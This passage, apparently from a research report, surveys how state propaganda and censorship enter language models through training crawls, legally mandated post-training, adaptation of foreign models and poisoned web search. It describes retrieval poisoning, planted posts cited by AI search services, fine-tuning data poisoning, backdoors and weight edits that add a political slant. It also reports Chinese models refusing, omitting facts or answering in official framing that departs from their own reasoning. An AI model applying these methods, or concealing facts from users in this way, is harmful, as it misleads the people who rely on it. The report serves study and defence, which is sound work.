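Controlled outlets' share of the English web hardly grew between the two dates, while independent public media almost vanished from the crawls. The number of controlled pages did more than double in 2016. But the jump since 2024 occurred because the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers telling crawlers not to visit their sites.

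Publishers block crawlers because they don't want AI companies to use their journalism without paying, and some, including The New York Times, have gone to court over it. A government that pays for its own news agency usually wants as many readers as possible and has no reason to keep crawlers out. Each publisher's decision is sensible on its own, but together they leave less independent reporting in free training data.

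The loss mostly affects coverage of recent events. A developer who combines old and new crawls still gets BBC articles from 2015, but little of what the BBC and similar broadcasters have published since they began blocking crawlers. Companies that can afford to license news can fill the gap, but developers who rely on free data can't, including many who build models for small countries. The figures don't cover privately owned newspapers, so they don't measure how much independent journalism remains in total.

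The labels also affect the numbers. Li and colleagues applied State Media Monitor's 2025 labels to every year. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share would have risen from 33 to 82 per cent, so most of the increase remains.

The new labels do change which publishers count as controlled. The United States now has about 9.2 million controlled pages in English, more than Russia's 8.3 million or China's 2.4 million. Many of the American pages date from years when the agency's journalists had editorial independence, so a count of controlled pages is a poor measure of how much hostile propaganda a model was trained on.

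### Languages with few other sources

State media supply a far larger share of pages in some smaller languages. In FineWeb-2, they supplied 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages, 8.3 per cent of Turkmen pages and 7.8 per cent of Belarusian pages. A high share isn't always a bad sign. The 6.8 per cent of Māori pages and 6.4 per cent of Scottish Gaelic pages that came from state media were all from independent public outlets, without which there would be even less good text in these languages.

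The Uyghur figure is the most striking and also the hardest to interpret. It represents only about 30,000 of 166,000 pages. Outlets labelled as controlled published 58.5 per cent of them, and outlets without a label published the rest. The "controlled" label also doesn't distinguish between governments. Radio Free Asia, an American broadcaster that long reported on the repression of Uyghurs, has the same label as Xinhua, China's state news agency. Anyone building a Uyghur model would need to know which government funded each page.

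State media sites supplied only 0.2 per cent of pages in Chinese, about an eighth of the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found by searching for wording instead of web addresses. The two studies used different training sets and lists of outlets, but the gap fits Waight and colleagues' finding that official text spreads well beyond official sites. Counts based on web addresses, including those for small languages, probably miss a lot of copied material.

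Governments also differ greatly in how much they publish for foreigners. Li and colleagues compared Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled outlets after removing repeated pages. Russia had 31,000 articles in its own language and 215,984 in English, while Ukraine had 17,951 in its own language and 4,066 in English.

Russian and Ukrainian outlets describe the same events differently. A Russian article describes Crimea as "rejoining" Russia in 2014, while a Ukrainian one describes Russia as annexing it. On most Crimean topics in English, at least 95 per cent of the statements the researchers extracted came from the Russian side. A model trained on the whole web would also learn from other countries' accounts, but one that relied on these outlets would learn mostly from Russia's.

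### Reading one government's news about a disputed border

The same articles can influence a model through retrieval. Li and colleagues tested this by having four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B) choose which country a disputed territory belonged to. They used 720 questions about 251 territories, asked in English and in the languages of the countries that claim them.

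In one setup, a model read only articles from the country whose language the question was in. A question about Crimea in Russian came with Russian state media, and the same question in Ukrainian came with Ukrainian state media. In another, it read articles from all the claimants together. The researchers measured how far the answers depended on language:

Δ = (C − N) / N

C is how often answers in the controlling country's language agreed with Wikipedia, and N is the average for the other claimants' languages. A value of 0 means the language made no difference, and 100 per cent means answers in the controlling country's language agreed with Wikipedia twice as often as the average for the other claimants' languages.

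When Llama and Command-R read only one government's English-language articles, the value rose above 100 per cent. Articles in the government's own language had a smaller effect. State media may take a harder line when writing for foreigners, or English text may influence models more. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

Giving the models every claimant's articles made all four more consistent across languages, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. Overall, adding state media articles reduced that agreement in 8 of 16 combinations of model and source and increased it in only 2. Adding Wikipedia articles increased it in 7 of 8, which is expected because the answers were scored against Wikipedia.

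The most dramatic results come from an artificial setup in which the chatbot searches only one government's newspapers, which an ordinary chatbot wouldn't do. The setup is more realistic for a language in which one state publishes most of the news. For example, someone who asks in Turkmen about a border may get an answer based on the only articles the search could find.

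## What do foreign models bring with them when a country adopts or adapts them?

Chinese models bring some of China's censorship with them. They refuse or slant answers on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, usually more in Chinese than in other languages, and some models that developers elsewhere have built from them still do so. There is much less evidence about Russian and American models. The best-documented case of a local model repeating another country's official line comes from Taiwan, where researchers started from an American model and probably introduced the Chinese government's positions by accident.

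### From a law to an answer

A law changes a model's answers only if the developer acts on it. The developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns about an event. In post-training, it can use example answers and ratings to teach the model to decline certain questions or give the official version. It can also run a separate program that blocks questions before they reach the model or deletes answers afterwards. People who download the model's weights get the effects of the filtering and post-training, but not the separate program, which stays on the company's servers.

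China's rules affect all of these steps. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the requirements of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must ensure their training data is lawful, and screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal output. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, they must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed this registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of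 political alignment*.

China's technical requirements and testing schemes were in place by 2024, as Ito and Takaguchi (2025) explain in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*. Under the main document, the Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services of February 2024, a model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history. A model that refuses everything political would therefore fail, which gives developers a good reason to teach it acceptable answers.

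The regulator also enforces the rules after launch. From April to July 2025, it ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. It reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for crawling the web, and that other companies had improved their software for blocking politically sensitive content. The party press also supplies approved text. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training Chinese models.

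### Refusing, leaving out and asserting

A model can withhold information by refusing to answer a question or by leaving the important part out of its answer. It can also make claims that favour a government, whether true or false. A refusal doesn't pass on the government's version, so refusal rates alone are a poor measure of propaganda.

Pan and Xu measured refusals and accuracy in four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025. They asked 145 questions about events censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked most of the models each question 100 times, in separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent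 of the time.

Between 8 and 22 per cent of the Chinese models' responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they failed to convey the key facts, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the GPT models. Some of these responses left out important facts. One Chinese model, asked about internet censorship, answered that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law and did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Other responses were false, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Beijing does not describe Liu this way, and the model may have made it up because its training data contained very little about him.

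The difference between Chinese and American models was much larger than the difference between Chinese and English questions to the same model, so a shortage of uncensored text in Chinese can't be the whole explanation. The two groups also differed much less on 30 milder questions, which is evidence against a general tendency to refuse. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one whose underlying version came out before the Interim Measures took effect. This suggests the rules matter, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, which may be why it refused less. Because the study is observational, it can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

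To test whether refusals depend on the place involved, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Four recent Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests in English when the cities were Chinese, 24.0 per cent when they were in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent when they were fictional. Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, offered a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but refused the version with Chinese cities and recommended official channels.

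The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government. They refused 53.7 per cent of requests to mobilise people in the government's favour, compared with 23.6 per cent of requests to express support for it. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors were stricter about collective action than about criticism. But the models refused 42 per cent of requests that only criticised a government, so they were less selective than the censors.

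When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusals between Chinese and foreign cities fell from about 62 percentage points to about 20. This was partly because the models more often deflected instead of refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels or giving a heavily qualified answer. Deflections made up 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and only 2 per cent in English. Counting only refusals would therefore have missed much of the censorship in Chinese.

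### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks models about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has a position. It then calculates the average share of the party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models.

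DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in only 5 per cent of English answers and 12 per cent of Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

In a later test with more questions, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* warns against comparing these scores with the earlier ones because the questions had changed. The differences between languages are still informative. A school in Mexico using this model in Spanish would see much less of Beijing's view than a family in Malaysia using it in Chinese. However, the test covers only the party's own narratives, so a low score in Spanish doesn't show how the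 model handles a border dispute in Latin America.

CAISI is not neutral. In a statement released with its DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But university researchers using other methods have found the same pattern, so there is little reason to doubt the direction of CAISI's results. Newer figures may be hard to find. In August 2026, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

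### Fewer refusals, more official language

Alibaba's Qwen models, which developers around the world build on, now refuse less often than they used to and give more answers that favour the Chinese government. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models that accept both pictures and text. It collected 21,708 answers in Chinese and English, mostly descriptions of politically sensitive photographs. Two language models judged whether each answer was a refusal and, separately, whether it advanced the Chinese government's narrative.

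| Model | Refusals | Answers favouring the official narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Most of the slanted answers replaced the sensitive subject with a harmless one. They called a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing a "military parade" and a detention facility a "vocational skills education and training center". Unlike a refusal, these descriptions don't show the user that something is missing.

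Several things besides political training changed between the four Qwen models. The newer ones are somewhat larger, the last has a different architecture, and typical answers became about four times as long, which leaves more room for a slanted phrase. Official narratives are also hard to recognise. Three experts often disagreed about which answers advanced one, and the judging models found fewer than half of the cases that most of the experts marked, so the true rates may be higher than those in the table. The rise from 4.8 to 33.0 per cent is still too large to dismiss. One plausible cause is the Chinese tests that penalise unnecessary refusals, since a fluent answer in official language would satisfy both sets of questions.

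The two non-Chinese models in the study also favoured the official narrative more often in Chinese (6.4 per cent) than in English (1.6 per cent). This fits Waight and colleagues' findings on state media in training data, but Fortune (2026) notes that such findings don't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated Western models.

DeepSeek's models behave similarly. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found few outright refusals but a good deal of omission and official phrasing. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, and on sensitive subjects the final answer often differed from the reasoning, evidently leaving out information the model had.

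### The app and the downloaded weights

A Chinese company's own app applies filters that don't come with the model's weights. When Pan and Xu entered certain prompts in Ernie Bot, it suggested changing the subject and erased the conversation. A ministry that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers avoids those filters, but not the effects of training. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself and still found Chinese Communist Party narratives. Yang and colleagues point out that *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, also found censorship in the weights.

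*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how DeepSeek's R1 and several other models, most of them Western, answered 100 questions about subjects that are sensitive in China. R1's answers differed clearly from the other models' answers, but those from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. Amazon may have changed the instructions that accompany each question, or the ordinary version may have gone through a filter that Amazon's lacked. Anyone considering a Chinese model should therefore test the exact version their users will get.

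In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers also looked for censorship inside the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They trained the base version to reproduce the post-trained version's internal activity on harmless text. The two versions then matched except on sensitive Chinese subjects. The researchers found no such exception when they did the same with Llama 2, an American model. This is good evidence that Alibaba added much of the censorship in post-training, so a developer who starts from the base version may avoid some of it. Facts that Alibaba filtered out of the pretraining data would still be missing.

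*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) located patterns of activity in Qwen3-8B that correspond to particular party narratives. When the researchers strengthened one of these patterns and asked the model what was on its mind, it responded with that narrative.

### Russian and American models

The evidence on Russian models is thin. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) cites a study in which GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, and YandexGPT, from the internet company Yandex, refused many questions about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen did the same with Chinese politicians. The refusals show that Russian developers are cautious about public figures at home, but not whether their models repeat the Kremlin's claims when they do answer, which matters more to a neighbouring country that might adopt one.

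The American government doesn't license chatbots as China does, but it can use its purchasing power. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. A company may ignore the order and still sell to everyone else. But the government is a valuable customer, and a developer is unlikely to train one model for federal agencies and another for the public.

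Two of the studies above offer a little evidence on American models. The foreign cities in Liu and colleagues' experiment included Washington and Atlanta. The four American models, at least three of which came out after the order, refused none of the requests about foreign democracies, so they showed no sign of protecting their own government from protest. They refused 22.9 per cent of the requests about China. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* also included 100 questions on sensitive American subjects and found no significant differences between the models. But it compared the models only with one another, so it could not have detected a slant they all shared.

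Neither study was designed to detect the order's effects. To do that, researchers would have to ask the same questions about American politics of model versions from before and after July 2025, much as Yang and colleagues compared generations of Qwen. Any change could have other causes, but finding no change would be reassuring.

### A Taiwanese chatbot with a Chinese national day

Developers who adapt a foreign model for their own country choose a base model, continue its pretraining on local text, train it on instructions with sample answers, and release the result. Instructions are scarce in most languages, so developers often translate an existing set or have a stronger model write a new one. A foreign narrative can come from the base model, the added text or the sample answers, and it will reach the public if nobody tests the model before release with questions that would reveal it.

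In October 2023 a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, put a trial chatbot called CKIP-Llama-2-7b online. Users soon found that it gave the national day as 1 October, which is China's, instead of 10 October, which is Taiwan's. It also gave China's anthem as the national anthem, Xi Jinping as the country's leader, and Chinese as its own nationality. Academia Sinica took it down on 9 October, as Radio Free Asia reported in *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023).

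The model combined Meta's Llama-2-7b with Atom-7b, a Chinese-language derivative of Llama 2. *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023) reports that most of the training material came from Wikipedia pages in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, abstracts of Taiwanese academic theses, and the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist project, a public collection of instructions with sample answers. Academia Sinica's president, James Liao, said the researcher had simply converted material from the mainland's simplified characters into traditional ones.

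Converting simplified characters to traditional ones changes an answer's appearance but not its content. If a student in Beijing asks when National Day is, 1 October is correct, but the same answer converted for a student in Taipei looks Taiwanese and is wrong. The Wikipedia pages and thesis abstracts did little to correct this, because few engineering or medical theses mention the national anthem and none are written as answers to a user's question.

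Lee Yuh-jye, a research fellow at Academia Sinica, instead blamed Chinese web content that the chatbot had absorbed through Llama 2 (Taipei Times, 2023). But Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese text, and the chatbot's answers about itself named Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory as its developers. A model is unlikely to learn to describe itself this way from ordinary web pages, but it easily could from sample conversations with a Chinese chatbot. Those conversations are therefore the likelier source, although Atom-7b may have contributed. Putting the same questions to Llama 2 and Atom-7b would help identify the source.

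Nobody noticed because the researcher had built the chatbot to analyse people and events of the Ming and Qing dynasties, and had not expected questions about the anthem or the constitution. To save time, he asked the public to help test it. A Taiwanese legislator called the incident "cognitive warfare", but nothing suggests that anyone in China had planned it or even knew about the project. Using an American base model did not protect the chatbot from the influence of Chinese sample answers. Taiwan's government has nonetheless used Llama 2 for its own official model, TAIDE-LX-7B, which more than ten manufacturers had begun to use, according to the Taipei Times' *NSTC releases new AI language model*.

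### What survives adaptation

The base model that a country adapts is now often Chinese. By CAISI's count, downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the same trend.

The first measurements of what adapted models retain come from Japan. Ito and Takaguchi tested Chinese models, versions of them fine-tuned for the Japanese market, and Western models, using questions that Fudan University and a Chinese standards institute had written to check models' compliance. Some of the Japanese versions still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards. The researchers have since turned to models that Southeast Asian developers built from Qwen, and identify refusals with a dictionary of typical phrases. This method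 misses fluent answers in official phrasing, which newer Qwen models increasingly give. The questions are also in simplified Chinese, so the results may exaggerate what a user in Bangkok would see in Thai.

*Guided Intelligence*, a report on the website of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, is more pessimistic. Its testers consistently found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove "information guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's policy of steering public opinion rather than just suppressing unwelcome facts.

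Other developers have had more success. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two approaches tried on R1. Some researchers fine-tuned it on factual answers to questions it used to refuse, and others found and edited the weights most closely associated with censorship. Both groups reported fewer refusals with little loss of ability. In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI released a version of Qwen3.8-27B and said it had removed the censorship. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), by the anoni.net community, found no independent replication of the company's measurements, and the company has an interest in the result because it publishes such models.

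A model that refuses fewer questions may still produce as much propaganda. A model that used to decline a question about Xinjiang may now answer it with the official account, and a developer who counts only refusals would record this as a success. Developers also need to test the languages and subjects that matter to their own users. A Kazakh developer would want to know how the model answers questions in Kazakh about Kazakhs in Xinjiang, and English questions about Tiananmen Square won't reveal that.

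Developers can also use a Chinese model as a teacher instead of a base. In distillation, a student model trains on text written by a teacher model. CTGT, a San Francisco company, distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS and compared teacher and student on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a question about China with a similar one that didn't concern China. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the teacher claimed that there was no evidence they existed. The student answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", as Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

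The student model had learned financial reasoning from DeepSeek, and CTGT's post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, acknowledges that the training data contained nothing sensitive about China. The experiment therefore showed only that censorship didn't spread through unrelated text between two different models, which is less surprising than the title suggests. A student trained on DeepSeek's answers about Xinjiang would very probably learn them, as it would anything else in its training data.

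*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's censorship did pass to models distilled from it. Some of those students were Qwen models, which already had political training, so their censorship may not have come from R1. CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Qwen student next. Comparing that student with one trained by an American teacher would help show whether the censorship came from the teacher or was already in the student.

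### Tampering on purpose

Censorship that a developer builds in to obey the law affects everyone who uses the model. Somebody who wanted to influence one country could tamper with a model more selectively.

The simplest method is to release an altered open-weight model and present it as a helpful local version. The people who removed censorship from R1 have shown that editing a model's weights can change its political answers while leaving its other abilities largely intact, and the same techniques could presumably add a slant. The influence operation CopyCop has probably used an altered model, but only as a writing tool. Investigators of the campaigns described above, from Rybar to GoLaxy, did not report any operator releasing an altered model for others to adopt.

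Poisoning fine-tuning data would take even less effort. Developers working in small languages depend on free instruction datasets, and a contractor could publish one in which a few hundred of a hundred thousand answers concerned a disputed village. Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment suggests this could work. So does CKIP-Llama-2-7b, where sample answers that were probably innocent had the effect a saboteur would have wanted. But deliberate attacks of this kind have so far been confined to experiments.

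A teacher model can also pass hidden traits to a student through harmless-looking text. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with lists of numbers, the teacher and student were copies of the same model, and research suggests that the effect depends on this shared starting point. A developer who trains one Qwen model on the output of another should therefore worry about it more than CTGT had to.

A backdoor would be harder to find than a general slant, and Hu and colleagues' experiments suggest that it could survive later training. In October 2026 the company Hirundo reported that the security of the code written by Alibaba's programming model, Qwen3-Coder, varied with the client named in the instructions. This resembles a backdoor trigger, but the model could have learned the association from ordinary training data. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's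 open-weight Qwen models*, nobody had replicated the finding by 1 November and the Qwen team had not responded. Hirundo also publishes a modified version of the model. Albergotti writes that American officials fear backdoors in Chinese models could steal users' information, but that nobody has produced solid evidence of one.

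## How does propaganda enter answers through web search?

Propaganda can enter a chatbot's answers through web search even if the developer has kept it out of the training data, because the search returns pages that nobody has vetted. Chatbots are most vulnerable on subjects with little reliable writing for the search to find, where one post on the right website can get into an answer within a day or so. On well-covered subjects, the search also returns accurate pages, and there is much less evidence that a planted page can prevail over them.

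### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how people in Tolvane voted in 1991. The chatbot first rewrites the question as search queries, such as "Tolvane referendum 1991 result". The planted story contains all these words. An accurate history of the village is unlikely to mention a referendum that never took place, so it matches the query less well.

A search engine then returns candidate pages, and a program called a reranker scores them for relevance and credibility. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which stuffing a text with the query's words skewed a language model's judgement of the text's relevance.

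Next, the system copies passages from the best-scoring pages into the model's input. A planted page that gives a date, a turnout and a result in two sentences suits this step better than a long chapter that only implies there was no vote. Finally, the model writes an answer and adds citations. The citations only partly show where the answer came from, because a chatbot may open a page without citing it, or cite a page it hardly used.

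### Five planted texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was the first experiment to attack this process by planting false text. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved passages. The researchers chose a question and a wrong answer, then wrote five texts and added them to a database of millions. Each text had to resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and had to lead the model to the wrong answer. The attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

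The millions of other texts offered little protection because nearly all of them were about something else, and the model reads only a handful of passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the PoisonedRAG attack works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among the retrieved passages. If a system retrieves five passages, three planted ones will always outnumber the correct ones.

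In PoisonedRAG, the researchers could put their texts straight into the database. Nobody outside a search company can do that to its index, so a propagandist on the live web has to wait for a crawler, outrank other pages and get past any filters, while the competing pages change from day to day. The paper's results apply better to closed collections, such as a ministry's document archive, if outsiders can add files to them.

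### Posting where chatbots already look

Liu, Hong and colleagues first put 120 questions to ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and the Chinese chatbot Kimi, to measure what an ordinary person could do on the live web. Each service's top 20 websites supplied between 20.5 and 70.8 per cent of its citations, and these sites mostly differed between services.

Many frequently cited sites publish whatever their users write. The researchers tested 22 publishing platforms connected with such sites. On 15 of them, it was fairly easy to open an account and post, and 18 published new posts within minutes or without any visible review.

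The researchers then invented a concept that had never appeared on the web and posted about it on platforms the services favoured. They included made-up names, phrases and figures as markers to make their text recognisable in answers. Eight of the ten services cited the posts within a week, the fastest after 24 hours and the slowest after more than five days. In the most successful case, markers appeared in 65.7 per cent of later answers.

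The researchers' choice of platform affected citations more than the number of posts did. In a comparison using pairs of similar, obscure topics, one article on a platform the services often cited had more effect on citations than over 20 posts on platforms they rarely cited. The researchers' own website did worst, with no citations from any of the services after a week and 40 posts.

This seems to conflict with Germain's experience, since the claim about eating hot dogs that he posted on his personal website fooled Google and ChatGPT within a day. Search engines may well rank a BBC journalist's site higher than a new blog. If so, a contractor with only a week would do better to post on somebody else's popular platform than to build another fake newspaper.

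Liu, Hong and colleagues chose topics with little competition and don't claim that the method could reliably change answers on any subject. The experiment shows how easily a new page can enter answers when hardly anyone else has written about the topic, as in Tolvane.

### Optimising pages for AI answers

Businesses already pay for this kind of placement. Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, means writing and placing pages so that AI services will retrieve, cite or summarise them. It grew out of search engine optimisation, and most of it is marketing, such as a hotel trying to get chatbots to recommend it. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 GEO companies and gives a forecast that the market will grow from about $1 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion in 2034.

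Generative engine optimization (GEO) companies advertise that they monitor chatbots' answers, write content and coordinate posts across several platforms. Liu, Hong and colleagues paid one of them $14 to promote a research topic that they had made up. Within 28 minutes, the company had published 13 posts across five platforms. Within an hour, an AI search service was citing one of the posts and repeating its markers. The purchase shows that such a campaign can be inexpensive, but a single case can't show how often these services succeed.

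Governments have begun to use the same methods. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes a fake American think tank called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. A marketing company with the Israeli government as a client set it up. In just over a week, the institute published more than 100 anonymous reports, apparently to influence search results and chatbots' answers.

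One of these, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), is on file in the US government's register of foreign agents. Although the connection is therefore public, someone who reads a chatbot's summary of an institute's research is unlikely to check the register. The number of reports is evidence of effort, but whether that effort worked depends on how often chatbots use them.

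The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes leaked documents that set out a Russian plan to "create an alternative information ecosystem" and so shape what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine, NATO and Western support. These documents are better evidence of intent than the Pravda network's sitemap or clumsy page design, although a plan may never be carried out.

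### Why copies look like corroboration

Five reports of an event are better evidence than one only if they are independent, so a journalist would try to find out where the story started. A model that has only the retrieved passages often can't trace it, particularly if each site that copied the story has changed the wording and removed the original source.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied how models choose between conflicting sources. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or thing, such as a date of birth. Because the subjects were fictional, the models couldn't rely on anything they had learned in training. The researchers measured the effect of naming the sources as

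SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Here P(A) is the probability that the model chooses the version in table A. If P(A) rises from 50 to 65 per cent when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, SP is 0.15. On average, models preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

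All the sources were invented, so a model's trust in the "Melvidra News Press" can only come from the name. CopyCop and DCWeekly gave their sites plausible news-outlet names to deceive people, and this may well work on models too.

Models that preferred more credible sources could also switch to a less credible source's version when it appeared more than once, even though repetition adds no new evidence. Most of the models rarely answered that the question couldn't be settled, though they had that option. The experiment tested small and medium-sized models choosing between two short tables, and the best current chatbots may be more careful. Still, it suggests why the number of copies a propaganda network publishes can matter more than what they say.

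Copies also keep a story available when a developer blocks one of its sources. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that by May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing the Pravda network but still repeated the same stories, now citing other unreliable Russian sources. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI companies data for blocking false claims, but the observation fits Pravda's practice of republishing stories from elsewhere.

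### The Foundation to Battle Injustice

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published *GEO for Geopolitics*, a study of how models handle stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary company, founded the organisation in 2021, and the European Union and the United States have sanctioned it.

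*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including the claim that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral about the claims in English, French and German, and collected about 3,000 answers.

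| Type of answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Endorsed the claim, or treated the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% |
| Discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions | 30.9% |
| Rejected or debunked the claim in some way | 52% |

In the first group, for example, GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence that processed human flesh had gone to frontline warehouses and Ukrainian shops. Mistral Small 3.2 supported a story linking Ukraine's power shortages to cryptocurrency mining by President Zelensky's circle, citing the foundation's supposed months-long investigation.

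The second group is harder to interpret because its answers left out something a reader would want to know but didn't necessarily support the claim. It would therefore be misleading to combine the two groups and report that nearly half of the answers spread propaganda.

The choice of models also limits what the figures can show about chatbots today. OpenAI told Euronews that it had retired GPT-4.1 Mini and had offered the tested version only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished assistant, which has extra checks. Two of the five models were small, cheap versions, so Miller's term for the group, "frontier models", does not fit them all.

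Miller, who led the study, reports that the answers cited the foundation's material through 437 different links on a group of sites that reinforced one another. Demos calls this "synthetic laundering", meaning that one source appears to be many. It also argues that the operators had prepared the pages for machines. On 98 per cent of the pages it checked, AI crawlers had permission to extract any amount of text. The articles were also full of statistics and invented attributions, with few expressions of doubt.

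flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a scathing blog post about the study, objects that none of this proves the pages were designed for models. Demos had treated a line of page code, "max-snippet:-1", as a strong sign of deliberate targeting. It tells search engines that they may show an excerpt of any length. But a common plugin for WordPress, the software behind a large share of websites, adds the line automatically. The web page for Demos' *Epistemic Security* (2026) contains it too.

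This objection is right. The other features don't settle the matter either, because confident prose full of numbers and invented experts also persuades human readers. A fair test would compare the foundation's pages with ordinary campaign sites built with the same software, or look for changes the operators made after chatbots began to search the web.

flyingpenguin also argues that the models may have remembered the stories from training. That is less convincing for answers with working links to the foundation's articles, which most likely came from a search. For the rest, Demos could have asked the same questions with search switched off. The researchers also wrote all the questions themselves, some of them leading, so 16.6 per cent is not an estimate of how often the public receives such answers.

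The study does show that material from a sanctioned operation reached the models' answers. The story about meat can mislead people whether or not its author had chatbots in mind. Intent matters more for predicting what operators will do next, since an operator who writes for models will adapt when developers change their search systems.

### False stories create their own data voids

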